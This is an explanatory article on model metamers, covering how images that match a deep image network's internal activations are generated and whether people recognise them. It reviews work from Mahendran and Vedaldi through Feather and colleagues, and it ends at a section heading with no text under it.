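# Whether the invariances of deep image networks match human perception

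## What a shared invariance is and how matching images are made

Deep image networks are programs that learn from large collections of photographs to recognise what a picture shows. Engineers use them to sort and search images, and neuroscientists use them as models of human vision, so it matters to both whether a network treats two pictures as the same when a person would. An *invariance* of a network is a change to a picture that leaves the network's internal activations the same. An invariance of a person is a change that leaves the person's judgement the same, and a shared invariance is one that holds for both. To find out how many invariances are shared, researchers make pictures that differ in their pixels but produce the same activations in a network, and then show them to people.

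### Layers, representations and the images that share one

The simplest kind of image network is a classifier. It takes the pixel values of a picture and gives a score for each category on a fixed list, and the category with the highest score is its answer. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most of this research, has 1,000 categories, such as goldfinch and hermit crab. The network computes the scores through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous one into a new list of numbers, called its activations. The list that a layer produces for a given picture is the picture's *representation* at that layer. Much of the research concerns the penultimate layer, because the difficult part of recognition has to be done by that point. The last step is only a linear classifier, which adds up the penultimate activations with different weights for each category (Engstrom,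 Tsipras and colleagues, 2019, *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*).

A classifier needs invariance. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, and the classifier has to reduce them to one of 1,000 labels. A dog in morning light and the same dog at dusk, seen from the other side, have little in common pixel by pixel, but both should be labelled "dog". Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, describe it as a common hypothesis that representations collapse irrelevant differences such as illumination and viewpoint. A network that simply copied its input to its output would never give the same output for two pictures that a person can tell apart, but it would recognise nothing. So it matters which invariances a network has, and having few of them is not a virtue in itself.

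Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, give the definition that makes this precise. Write f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on for the layers, and Fᵢ for the first i layers applied in order. The images that share a representation with a picture x at layer i form the set

Sᵢ(x) = { x′ : Fᵢ(x′) = Fᵢ(x) }

which mathematicians call a pre-image. In a feedforward network, where signals run only from input to output, this set can never shrink from one layer to the next. The proof takes one line. If x′ belongs to Sᵢ(x), then layer i+1 receives exactly the same numbers for x′ as for x, so it computes the same result for both, and x′ belongs to Sᵢ₊₁(x) as well. A difference that has disappeared at one layer cannot come back at a later one.

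Pictures that match at one layer may have differed at an earlier one, so the set of matching pictures usually grows through the network. Most networks contain an operation called ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero, so −1 and −4 both become 0. Many layers also subsample, keeping some values and dropping their neighbours. Both operations remove differences between pictures. The set is largest at the output, and the set of pictures that merely get the same label is larger still, because many different lists of scores give the same label the highest score.

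Invariance cannot shrink from one layer to the next, but it need not grow. Jacobsen and colleagues built a classifier entirely from invertible layers, which keeps every detail of the picture up to the final step and then reads the category scores off only a small part of the result. Its error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, against 28.7% for VGG19, a conventional network. Good accuracy therefore does not depend on the gradual build-up of invariance seen in ordinary architectures. Residual networks require a further qualification, because a side connection carries a signal around a few layers and adds it back afterwards. Matching the activations inside the bypassed stretch leaves the signal on the side connection unmatched, so the difference can reappear in later layers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural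 networks*, avoided this problem by matching only at points where all the routes have rejoined.

### Metamers, from colour to networks

Vision scientists called the members of such a set metamers long before deep networks existed. Metamers are stimuli that differ physically but look identical. Plenoptic's *Conceptual Introduction*, the guide to a software library for generating metamers, explains the standard example, colour. Visible light has wavelengths of about 400 to 700 nanometres. Recording a light's energy at every fifth nanometre in that range takes 61 numbers, but a screen reproduces colours with three.

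Three lights are enough because most people have three classes of cone, the receptor cells for colour, and each class reduces the whole spectrum to a single level of response. In the classic matching experiment, an observer looks at a test light of one wavelength and adjusts the strengths of three other lights until their mixture looks the same. Most people need three lights for this, but some colour-blind people, who have only two classes of cone, can do it with two. The test light and the mixture can have very different spectra, but they produce the same cone responses. The rest of the visual system receives only those responses, so it cannot tell the lights apart. The earlier argument about layers applies here too, with the cones as the first layer.

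Freeman and Simoncelli (2011), in *Metamers of the ventral stream*, extended the idea from the eye to the brain. They modelled a middle stage of the pathway that handles visual patterns, where responses are averaged over regions that widen with distance from the centre of gaze. They then generated new images to test the model. If the model discards the same information as the brain, two images that produce the same responses in the model should look alike to a person.

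Feather and colleagues applied the same reasoning to deep networks for vision and for hearing. They call the result a *model metamer*, a generated image whose representation at a chosen layer nearly equals that of an original image, called the target. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues call these images "identically represented inputs" in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021). *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the method to networks that process graphs, which are data made up of nodes and links.

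The name "model metamer" can mislead slightly, because colour metamers look alike to people by definition, while a model metamer is only guaranteed to match its target inside the model. Researchers have to test whether people also find the two alike. Nanda and colleagues write the requirement for human agreement as g_human(x) ≈ g_human(x′) for every pair of images in the shared set, where g_human is the human representation. Nobody can read g_human directly from a brain, so researchers ask people for judgements instead.

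The test starts with the network rather than the person because generating a metamer requires a system's parameters and its exact responses. Researchers have these for a network but, as Feather and colleagues note, not for a human visual system. They can therefore identify things that a network discards and check whether people discard them too, but they have no comparable way to do the reverse. If a network passes, people share its invariances, but it may still lack many invariances that people have.

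### Two directions of mismatch

A network and a person can disagree in two ways. The network can discard something that people see, so that two images share a representation in the network but look different to people. Model metamers expose this mismatch. The network can also respond to something that people do not notice, which is the better-known failure. An *adversarial example* is an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, yet the network changes its answer. Jacobsen and colleagues describe ordinary networks as both too sensitive to changes that are irrelevant to the task and too invariant to changes that matter for it.

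*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines the two failures in parallel. Both definitions start with an image x for which the network's label, f(x), agrees with the label people give it, O(x). They then consider an altered image x′ that differs from x by less than some small amount ε.

- The result is a sensitivity-based adversarial example if f(x′) ≠ f(x). The assumption is that a change this small leaves the human label alone.
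- It is an invariance-based adversarial example if f(x′) = f(x) while O(x′) ≠ O(x), and people still recognise x′ as something on the list of categories.

Their example of the second kind is a handwritten 3. Changing 20 pixels turns it into a 5 for any human reader, but an overly invariant classifier still labels it 3. Model metamers are also of this second kind, though the concept is looser. The procedure that makes them doesn't limit how far the image may move from the target. In the version that Feather and colleagues use, it also doesn't push the image to look different to people, so any difference they see comes from the network.

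At each training step, adversarial training searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, then trains the network to give the changed image its correct label. A network trained this way is a *robust network*, and one trained without adversarial training is a *standard network*.

Fixing one mismatch may reduce the other, but it doesn't logically have to. Feather and colleagues explain why by describing two sets of images around any target. The first contains the images that people cannot tell from the target, and the second contains the images that the network puts in the same category as the target. Robustness to adversarial examples means that the first set lies inside the second. The second set can still contain any number of images that people would call something else or would not recognise at all.

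Tramèr and colleagues show that training a network to ignore small pixel changes can cause errors. If training forces the network to keep its label for every change smaller than ε, and one of those changes turns the picture into a different object for people, then the training has forced a mistake. They demonstrated this on a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed to label 87% of test images correctly after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Within that limit they produced digits that people read as a different number. The classifier agreed with people on 60% of the digits made by an automatic procedure and 12% of those made by hand. The same amount of pixel change can be trivial to people in one case and change which object they see in another, so no single ε is right for every picture. Such cases are unusually easy to find with handwritten digits, and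 photographs may behave differently at the much smaller values of ε that training can currently enforce on them. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether robust networks have more human-like invariances.

### The objective and the steps

Almost all the studies generate their images by minimising some version of one formula. Mahendran and Vedaldi set it out for deep image networks, with squared distances; Nanda and colleagues write it as

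L(x) = ‖g(t) − g(x)‖ / ‖g(t)‖ + λ · R(x)

Here g is the network up to the chosen layer, t is the target image and x is the image under construction. The double bars denote Euclidean length, so the first term is the distance between the activation vectors of x and t, divided by the length of t's vector. It equals 0 for a perfect match and 1 for an image that produces no activation. Without the division, layers with larger activations would have larger errors for equally good matches, and a fixed λ would have a different effect at each layer.

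In the second term, R(x) is a *natural-image prior*, also called a regulariser, which is a penalty that is low for smooth or natural-looking pictures and high for others. It does not depend on the target. The number λ sets the penalty's weight. When λ is zero, only the match between representations counts, which is prior-free generation.

The procedure goes as follows.

1. Run the target through the network and record g(t).
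2. Choose a seed image to start from, usually random noise. Feather and colleagues began with a nearly uniform grey with a faint random grain, because noise does not favour any class of object.
3. Run the current image through the network and compute L(x).
4. Work out how L(x) would respond to a small change in each pixel. Backpropagation, the standard method for passing derivatives back through the layers, supplies all these values in one sweep.
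5. Shift every pixel slightly in the direction that lowers L(x), and go back to step 3.

This is gradient descent, the method used to train the network, but it changes the image's pixels instead of the network's weights, which stay fixed.

Feather and colleagues ran 24,000 steps of gradient descent for each image, halving the maximum step size every 3,000 steps so that the image could settle. ReLU made this particularly difficult because its slope is zero for negative inputs, so when the starting noise leaves a unit switched off, the derivative doesn't show how to switch it on. They therefore treated the slope as 1 for all inputs at the layer they were matching. Even then, descent may not reach a perfect match, because the formula is not convex and descent can get stuck, so a careful study checks each match before using the image.

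### A network with two pixels

In a toy example, an image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and the network outputs their sum. The target image is (3, 5), so its representation is 8. Every image on the line x₁ + x₂ = 8 is a metamer of the target, including (4, 4), (7, 1) and (0, 8).

With no prior, descent from the seed (0, 0) begins with a sum below the target of 8. Raising either pixel by the same amount reduces the error equally, so the two derivatives are equal and every step adds the same amount to both pixels. The image passes through (1, 1) and (2, 2) and stops at (4, 4), where the sum is right. From the seed (6, 0), the sum is 2 too low. Descent again splits the difference evenly and stops at (7, 1).

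| Image | x₁ | x₂ | Sum | Difference (x₁ − x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 | 5 | 8 | −2 |
| First seed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Metamer from first seed | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Second seed | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Metamer from second seed | 7 | 1 | 8 | 6 |

The sum, which the network registers, now equals the target's. The difference between the pixels, which the network discards, is still the seed's rather than the target's −2, because changing it would not have improved the match. To a viewer who sees both pixels, (7, 1) looks much more like the seed than the target, since it lies about 1.4 units from the seed and 5.7 from the target.

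Suppose we add a prior R(x) equal to the squared difference between the two pixels, a crude preference for smoothness. Descent from either seed now leads to (4, 4), where the sum is 8 and the penalty is zero. That image is only 1.4 units from the target, so a viewer would judge it a far better match than (7, 1), although the network is the same in both cases. The prior determines the difference between the pixels, which the network discards. The result is close to the target because this target happens to be fairly smooth; for a target of (0, 8), descent would still produce (4, 4).

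Real images behave in much the same way when the model is simple enough. A tutorial for plenoptic uses a model that only blurs its input, so it keeps the coarse layout and discards fine detail. The target is a photograph of Einstein. Starting from a noise seed, descent produces an Einstein covered in static. Starting from a portrait of Marie Curie, it produces a blurry Einstein overlaid with the fine lines of her portrait. A plain blurred Einstein would also have been a metamer, but descent leaves in place any detail of the seed that the model discards.

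Deep networks are nonlinear, and the directions they discard vary from one image to the next, so thousands of descent steps can gradually reduce what the seed contributes. Still, Engstrom and colleagues found that in standard networks an image matched to a target tends to look nearly identical to its seed. Part of the explanation is probably that these networks react strongly to changes too small for people to notice. Such changes can produce almost any representation, so descent needs to alter the seed only slightly.

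A single metamer that people cannot recognise proves that the network has at least one invariance that people lack. A recognisable one proves much less, because it is only one member of an enormous shared set, and which member the procedure picks depends on the seed and the prior. This is relevant to a disagreement between studies over whether the network's later layers, those near the output, have invariances much like those of people. Nanda and colleagues cite Mahendran and Vedaldi as concluding that they do and earlier work by Feather as concluding that they do not. Nanda's group attributes the conflict mainly to the formula, above all to whether it includes a prior. Mahendran and Vedaldi add one because the network discards low-level detail that a viewer needs to make sense of the result. Feather and colleagues leave the prior out because it can hide the divergence they are looking for.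 The prior may not account for all of the conflict, because the studies also asked different things of their observers, and some relied on the researchers' own visual judgement.

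## Reconstructions guided by a natural-image prior

In 2014 Mahendran and Vedaldi wanted to know how much of a picture they could rebuild from its representation alone, which they call the picture's code. They were not trying to compare networks with people. The code probably kept the colours if the rebuilt picture has them right, and it probably dropped a leg's position if that position varies between pictures rebuilt from different seeds. Both inferences assume that the detail came from the code and not from the natural-image prior, and that assumption is the weak point of most later work.

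### Total variation and the limit on pixel values

Their formula adds two penalties to the mismatch between representations. The first keeps pixel values within the range that photographs use:

R₆(x) = Σ |xᵢ|⁶

Here xᵢ is the value of one pixel with the mean subtracted. Doubling a pixel's value multiplies its penalty by 64, so the term hardly affects moderate values but strongly penalizes extreme ones.

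The second penalty, *total variation*, compares each pixel with its neighbours to the right and below:

R_TV(x) = Σ [ (x_right − x)² + (x_below − x)² ]^(β/2)

The sum runs over all the pixels in each colour channel. A flat grey image scores zero and static scores very high. The exponent β controls how heavily sharp edges are penalised relative to gradual changes. If brightness rises by 10 along a row of pixels, then with β = 1 the penalty is 10 whether the rise happens in a single jump or in five steps of 2. With β = 2, the penalty is 100 for the single jump but only 20 for the five steps. The usual choice is β = 1, but it left isolated spikes in the reconstructions at the points where the network's subsampling layers sample the image. Setting β = 2 removed the spikes but blurred the edges.

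For an image of two pixels side by side, total variation with β = 2 is the squared difference used as the prior in the toy example. That prior supplied the difference that the network had dropped and left the sum at 8, a perfect match. Most priors make the match worse. Suppose we instead penalise the sum of the squared pixel values, with a weight of 0.5 against the squared error in the sum. This prior also fills in the missing difference, but descent now stops at (3.2, 3.2), where the sum is 6.4 instead of 8.

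### Inverting a network layer by layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi applied the method to a close copy of AlexNet, a 2012 classifier trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. The network has five convolutional layers, which apply small filters across the picture and preserve its layout, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit draws on the whole picture. It has 20 stages, counting each ReLU, pooling and normalisation step separately. The last stage, fc8, holds the 1,000 category scores. They inverted every stage for 100 photographs not used in training, each at total-variation weights of 0.5, 5 and 50.

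They gave the remaining mismatch as a percentage of the average distance between the representations of two different photographs in the set, so an error of 100% would mean the generated image was no closer to its target than a random photograph.

| Stage | Error, weight 0.5 | Error, weight 5 | Error, weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 10.0% | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| Fifth convolution | 12.6% | 15.4% | 25.7% |
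| Second fully connected layer | 12.8% | 15.4% | 17.1% |
| Category scores (fc8) | 5.3% | 5.9% | 8.5% |

The strongest prior quadruples the error at the first layer, which retains nearly everything in the picture, including the fine detail that the prior smooths away. At fc8, the layer that outputs the category scores, the same prior raises the error only from 5.3% to 8.5%. Many different images produce similar category scores, so gradient descent can find a smooth image that nearly matches them.

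Reconstructions from the first few stages matched the original almost exactly. Those from all the convolutional layers still looked like photographs of the same scene, though they became fuzzier with depth. The fully connected layers produced arrangements of parts similar but not identical to the original's. For a picture of a flamingo, the last stages produced several copies of the bird or its parts, in different places and at different sizes. Some elements of the original remained identifiable even at fc8, including when the original was an abstract pattern outside the ImageNet categories.

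These pictures support the view that later layers keep recognisable content, but they also show a mismatch with human perception. Someone who looks at the flamingo reconstruction may well recognise a flamingo, but will also notice the extra birds, which make little difference to the network's category scores.

### How the strength of the prior was chosen

For the published pictures, Mahendran and Vedaldi weighted the prior at 0.5 for the first six stages, 5 for the next six and 50 for the last eight. At fc8, the weakest prior gave the most accurate reconstructions, but they chose the strongest, partly because its images were easier to interpret. They explained that the method ought to produce visually meaningful images. This choice is reasonable for illustrating what a code contains, but it makes the pictures circular as evidence of shared invariances, because the setting was selected partly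 so that they would make sense to people.

The 2014 paper also reports reconstructions made with a much weaker prior. The matches at the deepest layers remained very accurate, but the images had "barely any resemblance to a natural image". The same network and procedure therefore produced both of the results that later studies seem to disagree about, with only the weight of the penalty changed.

The 2014 study included no human experiment, so the descriptions of the pictures are the researchers' own. The extended version, *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016), includes a small experiment in which 13 people chose which of two reconstructions was easier to understand. They were not asked whether the reconstructions looked like the original. The researchers also checked the matches by feeding each reconstruction back to the network.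 With a suitable prior, the network usually gave more than 80% of the reconstructions the same label as the original.

### Blurring, small movements and Fourier steps

Many later priors come from feature visualisation, a related technique that searches for an image that strongly activates one unit of a network. The search has no target image but runs into the same difficulty. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, report that without a prior it produces noise and meaningless fine patterns. They think that layers that skip pixels are an important cause. Backpropagation through such a layer leaves a checkerboard pattern in the derivatives, which descent then copies into the image.

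One remedy is to blur the image repeatedly during the search, as *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) does in combination with other priors. Each blur removes fine detail, and the search restores only the detail that consistently helps the objective. Like total variation, blurring suppresses real edges along with the noise.

Another remedy is to move the image slightly at random before each optimization step. Olah and colleagues shifted it by up to 16 pixels, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and rescaled it by up to 5%. A pattern that works only when it lines up exactly with the pixels that the network samples will fail after a small shift, but a beak will remain recognizable. This prior does not penalize sharp edges. It selects images whose effect on the network survives small movements, which people also ignore. It therefore favours the part of the shared set where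 the network already behaves somewhat like a person.

The Fourier method treats an image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine. Olah's group adjusted the strengths of these waves instead of the individual pixels. They scaled the strengths so that a step of a given size alters broad waves more than fine ones. They also separated the colour channels, which tend to vary together in photographs. These changes can affect which minimum descent reaches, although the formula and its minima stay the same. The group was unsure whether to call the method a regulariser, though it seemed to reduce fine patterns even with every other prior switched off. A study can therefore favour natural-looking images even with λ set to zero, because of the coordinates in which it takes its steps.

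### A generator that has never seen a photograph

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, dropped the total-variation penalty and put a second network in its place. This generator, f, turns a fixed block of random noise, z, into an image. Its weights θ, about two million of them in the standard version, start at random values, and descent alters them instead of the pixels. In the notation used so far, the method looks for

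θ* = argmin ‖g(f_θ(z)) − g(t)‖²

and the finished image is f_θ*(z). Nothing in the formula penalises an unnatural image, and the generator can produce almost anything, including static. It reaches some images much faster than others, however. When Ulyanov's group trained it to reproduce a single given picture, it fitted a photograph far sooner than it fitted white noise or the same photograph with its pixels shuffled. For most uses they therefore limit the number of steps, so that descent ends while the image still looks natural.

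They inverted AlexNet with this generator and compared the images by eye with those produced using total variation. The generator's images were much clearer, especially at the first two fully connected layers, where they were often interpretable while the total variation images were still noisy.

This is further evidence that the later layers keep recognisable content. The generator's structure favours smooth regions and repeated local patterns, so it may well produce the clean surfaces. But the generator was not trained on images of animals, so if a recognisable animal appears in the image, the information about its shape must have come from the classifier.

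### Decoders learned from photographs

A decoder trained on photographs learns what natural images tend to look like. In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a network to predict ImageNet photographs from their codes by minimizing squared pixel error. The prediction that minimizes this error is the average of all the natural images that share a code. This average is blurred where those images differ, so the blur indicates which details the code does not determine.

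The two-pixel network shows the risk. Suppose that in every training picture the right pixel is 2 higher than the left. A decoder trained on these pictures learns to turn a sum of 8 into (3, 5). It reproduces the target perfectly, although the network's output contains no information about the difference between the pixels. Dosovitskiy and Brox observed the same effect with HOG and SIFT, two older hand-designed image descriptions that they computed from greyscale copies. The decoders still produced colours, which were often right for sky, sea, grass and trees, and occasionally wrong.

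With AlexNet, their decoder recovered colours and rough positions even from the category scores, whereas the 2014 reconstructions had lost both at that depth. The prior does not seem to explain all of this. When they changed a red apple to green and to blue, the decoder could still recover the colour from the scores. A decoder that relied on the usual colours of apples would be unlikely to produce a blue one. Most of the information was in the small scores of categories outside the top five.

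The two results are compatible if the code varies with colour across natural images but does not determine colour across all possible images. Gradient descent can then reach nearly the right scores with the wrong colours by using patterns that no photograph contains. Whether the network keeps colour therefore depends on whether one considers only natural images or all possible images.

A decoder's output also may not reproduce the target features when it is fed back into the network. In *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2016) measured the error in both pixels and features. They trained a new decoder with a three-part penalty: the pixel error, the mismatch in a network's features, and a term that rises when a second network can tell the output from a real photograph. The errors at AlexNet's first fully connected layer were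 as follows, where 100% is again the average distance between two different photographs.

| Method | Error in pixels | Error in representation |
|---|---|---|
| Descent with total variation | 80% | 19% |
| Decoder trained on pixel error alone | 46% | 79% |
| Decoder with the three-part penalty | 55% | 48% |

The decoder trained on pixels produces the images closest to the original photograph, but they are the furthest from it in the network's representation. These images are estimates of what the original looked like, not model metamers.

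More recent decoders use diffusion models, which generate images by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (2021) introduced one called RCDM, which can generate many images from a single representation. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) suggests that qualities shared by all of these samples are in the representation and that qualities that vary are not. The inference from varying qualities is safer, because a shared quality may come from the decoder. If every sample has green grass, the representation may specify green, or the decoder may have learned that grass is green.

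*Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (Shirahama, Yamashita and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely RCDM's images match their target representations, using 200 photographs and the penultimate layer of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier. The images looked plausible, but their average squared distance from the target was 277, compared with 71 for the nearest other photograph in the source collections. On average, then, an existing photograph matched the target better than the generated image did. *FeatInv* (Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2025) also obtained natural-looking images with loose matches, working from the last feature maps of three classifiers, before they are averaged over positions. The cosine similarity between original and generated features, which is 1 when two lists of activations point in the same direction, was between 0.40 and 0.61. The classifiers gave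 the generated image the same top label as the original in 63% to 81% of cases. When the decoder received only the averaged features, the cosine similarity fell to between 0.09 and 0.18, and the labels matched in only about 20% of cases.

Shirahama's group then built a method that leaves an existing diffusion model unchanged and, at every step, pushes the emerging image towards the target's representation. This takes about two and a half hours per image and reduced the average distance to 8.6. Even with a natural-image prior and a close match, three graduate students found no main object of the original recognisable in 17.1% of their ratings. The group attributes this partly to the generator and possibly also to ResNet-50 itself.

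### Which matching images a prior can reveal

The best defence of priors is that networks are built for photographs. Mahendran and Vedaldi argued in 2016 that a classifier's behaviour is essentially unspecified, and of comparatively little interest, on images unlike those it was trained on. On this view, the useful question is which natural images have a given representation, and a search without a prior wastes effort on images that the network will never process in use. They wanted to find images that differ from the original but share its representation, because those reveal the network's invariances.

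Using a natural-image prior makes sense for studying how a network handles ordinary pictures, but the resulting reconstructions don't establish that people share the network's invariances. That would require people to perceive all the images that the network represents identically as the same, and the prior excludes most of those images before anyone looks at them. Running the search from several seeds helps only a little, because the same prior constrains every result. Learned decoders can produce an even narrower range of images. Dosovitskiy and Brox acknowledge that their 2016 decoder returns a single image per code, and that nothing in its training encourages it to produce others.

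A prior-guided image is more informative when it looks wrong. Static from an unconstrained search can be explained by the network never having been trained on static, but that explanation is weaker when the search has favoured natural images and still returns a scrambled animal. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2016 reconstructions from a deeper network, VGG-VD-16, a monkey's eye was about 20% too large, and some pictures contained several copies of the animal or its parts. They concluded that the deepest layers treat an original image and a number of scrambled parts as equivalent, which people do not.

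## Human recognition of images generated without a prior

When λ is zero and the seed is noise, neither the formula nor the seed supplies anything recognisable. If people can still tell what the finished image shows, that content must have come from the network. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) used this reasoning to test image and speech networks in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*. They started from noise, matched one layer at a time and asked people to identify the resulting metamers. People recognised those from the early layers but not those from the deeper ones.

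In the reviews that NeurIPS published with the paper, one reviewer objected that some of these images were not metamers, because their activations correlated at only about 0.9 with the target's, even though the target itself would match exactly. Descent also seemed to have more trouble at deeper layers, so poor matching might explain part of the drop in recognition. The reviewer thought the results for early layers and the output were predictable in any case, since early layers discard little and researchers already knew that patches of static can produce any set of category scores at the output. That left open where recognition fails between the early layers and the output, and whether it fails gradually.

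### Which images count as a match

Four years later a partly different group, again led by Feather, repeated the test on many more networks and set explicit conditions for a match. They started each 24,000-step descent from faint grey noise, with a standard deviation of 0.05 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. The cap on step size began at a Euclidean distance of 1 and was halved repeatedly. The longest permitted steps still add up to almost 6,000 units, while an all-black picture of 224 by 224 pixels is only 388 units from an all-white one. The cap therefore can't be the reason an image still looked like its starting noise.

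A metamer matches the target's activations across the whole of the chosen layer. In a convolutional layer, each activation corresponds to a particular position in the image, so a metamer has to reproduce the target's features in the right places, and a scrambled version of the target would not match.

Feather's group kept an image only if it met two conditions. The first was that its activations resembled the target's far more than chance would produce, on three measures. One was the Pearson correlation (squared), which compares the activation values. Another was the Spearman correlation, which compares only their rank order, so a few very large activations cannot dominate it. The third was the signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

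SNR = 10 · log₁₀ [ Σ x² / Σ (x − y)² ]

Here x is the target's activations and y is the metamer's. The ratio is another way to express the distance that descent minimises. The SNR is 20 decibels when the distance between the two activation vectors is a tenth of the target vector's length, and 40 when it is a hundredth. The correlations alone would miss some bad matches. For example, an image that doubled every one of the target's activations would have perfect correlations but an SNR of 0.

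To find out what chance produces, the group computed the same three measures for 1,000,000 random pairs of pictures from the training set. They discarded a metamer if it fell within the range of those pairs on any measure. This test is strict because ImageNet's 1,000 categories are roughly equal in size, so about a thousand of the random pairs should show the same kind of object. A metamer of a goldfinch therefore had to match its target more closely than two photographs of goldfinches usually match each other.

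The second condition was that the network gave the metamer and the target the same label from the 16 categories in the human task. Very few images met the first condition but failed this one.

### The task for human observers

The targets were 400 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, 25 for each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, clock, knife and truck. On each trial, a cross appeared for 300 milliseconds, then a picture for 300 milliseconds, then a mask of random noise for another 300. The mask cuts short visual processing of the picture. The participant then clicked one of 16 icons. Random guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time.

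Feather's group asked participants for the category of each image, rather than whether a metamer looked identical to its target, because people can spot many differences that don't affect recognition. Each of the 400 photographs appeared only once to each participant, either as the original or as a metamer from one layer of one network, so nobody could identify a metamer by remembering its target.

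The participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 417 who started, 341 passed a trial run of 12 pictures and went on to the main experiment. The main experiment included 16 trials that just showed one of the icons, and the researchers dropped anyone who missed more than one of these trials. That left 270 people across 12 experiments, a little over 20 in each.

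In earlier laboratory sessions, people named 88.8% of ordinary photographs correctly in the same task. The online participants did about as well or better in every experiment, so 300 milliseconds is long enough to recognize a normal picture. A longer look might have helped with some badly degraded images, but it seems unlikely to matter much for those from the deepest layers, because many of them still looked like noise to the researchers, who could study them for as long as they liked.

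### Results for ten standard networks

The first experiment used five networks that had learned from ImageNet: AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet50, ResNet101 and CORnet-S, whose stages follow the areas of the primate visual system. The second used five that had learned from larger collections:

| Network | Design | Source of the extra training |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (SWSL) | Residual | Very large collection, mostly without careful labels |
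| ResNeXt101 (SWSL) | Residual | The same |
| ResNet50 (CLIP) | Residual | Pictures paired with captions |
| ViT-B/32 (CLIP) | Transformer | Pictures paired with captions |
| ViT-Large | Transformer | Larger labelled collection |

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and repeatedly combines information from all of them, instead of applying small filters across the image. CLIP is a vision-language model, which learns to pair images with their captions. The experiment used only the part of CLIP that processes images.

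People easily recognised metamers from the early stages of most of the ten networks. For all ten, human recognition declined through the network and came close to the chance level of 6.25% at the latest stages, while each network still recognised its own metamers as well as it recognised photographs.

The good results for early layers are weak evidence of shared invariances. An early layer discards so little information that its metamers look almost identical to the target, so people recognise them just as they recognise the original photograph. Metamers from later layers differ visibly from their targets, so only these test whether people can still recognise an image after changes to which the network is invariant.

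For each network, the group compared people's accuracy with the network's accuracy on the same images. The study's preprint, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2022), *Model metamers illuminate divergences between biological and artificial neural networks*, gives the F statistic for the first five networks, a ratio that would be around 1 if people and the network did equally well overall. It ranged from 424 for CORnet-S to 1,612 for VGG-19. In all ten networks, the gap in accuracy was larger than random reshuffling of the data would plausibly produce (P < 0.0001).

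Part of that gap was certain in advance. The network's accuracy could hardly fall, because the group had already discarded every image that the network labelled differently from its target. Comparing people's accuracy with guessing is more informative, but the first experiment is less precise on this. It spread each participant's 400 pictures over about 40 combinations of network and stage, so the 22 participants gave roughly 220 answers for each combination. With that many answers, a true accuracy of 8% would be hard to tell from the 6.25% expected from guessing.

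Accuracy near chance could also result from people making the same mistakes. If everyone took the metamers of cats for dogs, nobody would get a cat right, yet the images would still contain information about the target. To check for this, Feather and colleagues pooled data from 104 participants in all the experiments that included the standard AlexNet or ResNet50. They randomly divided the participants into two halves 1,000 times, each time tabulating which categories each half chose for each kind of target. At the later stages, the two halves' tables agreed no better than chance, so people were not making the same mistakes and appear to have been guessing.

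A similar check tested whether some metamers were consistently easier to recognise than others. It used an AlexNet trained on photographs with small random changes added, as a comparison for adversarial training. People recognised this network's final-stage metamers no better than chance overall. The researchers split 40 participants into two halves and picked out the 50 metamers that one half had recognised most often and the 50 it had recognised least often. The other half did not do reliably better on the first 50 (p = 0.165). For metamers from the network's third convolutional stage, participants did agree on which ones were easier.

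### Brain predictions and larger training sets

The first five networks ranked very differently on Brain-Score, a benchmark that mainly measures how well a network's activations predict the responses of neurons in macaque monkeys. CORnet-S ranked 1st, VGG-19 2nd, ResNet101 4th, ResNet50 11th and AlexNet 59th. People nevertheless failed to recognise the late metamers of all five.

Feather and colleagues compared the Brain-Score results of 26 networks for four visual areas with how well people recognised metamers from the same stage. The correlations for the two later areas were modest, and none was statistically significant after they corrected for testing several areas. Given the measurement noise, the correlation for the last area could have been as high as about 0.92.

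This seems odd at first, because if a stage's activations predicted a monkey's neurons perfectly for every possible image, a metamer of that stage would produce the same neural responses as its target. The metamer should then look like the target to the monkey, at least as far as those neurons are concerned. So the predictions must either leave out part of what recognition needs or fail on images like these metamers. A benchmark built from a fixed set of pictures does not test for the second possibility.

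Larger training sets don't seem to make metamers more recognisable either, although they do make networks better at pictures unlike ordinary photographs, such as line drawings and silhouettes. Over the same 26 networks, the correlation between performance on such pictures and the recognisability of the metamers was about −0.16 on one benchmark and −0.17 on another, and neither differed reliably from zero. This suggests that the metamer problem is not just another case of networks doing badly with unfamiliar pictures.

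### Whether the procedure caused the failure

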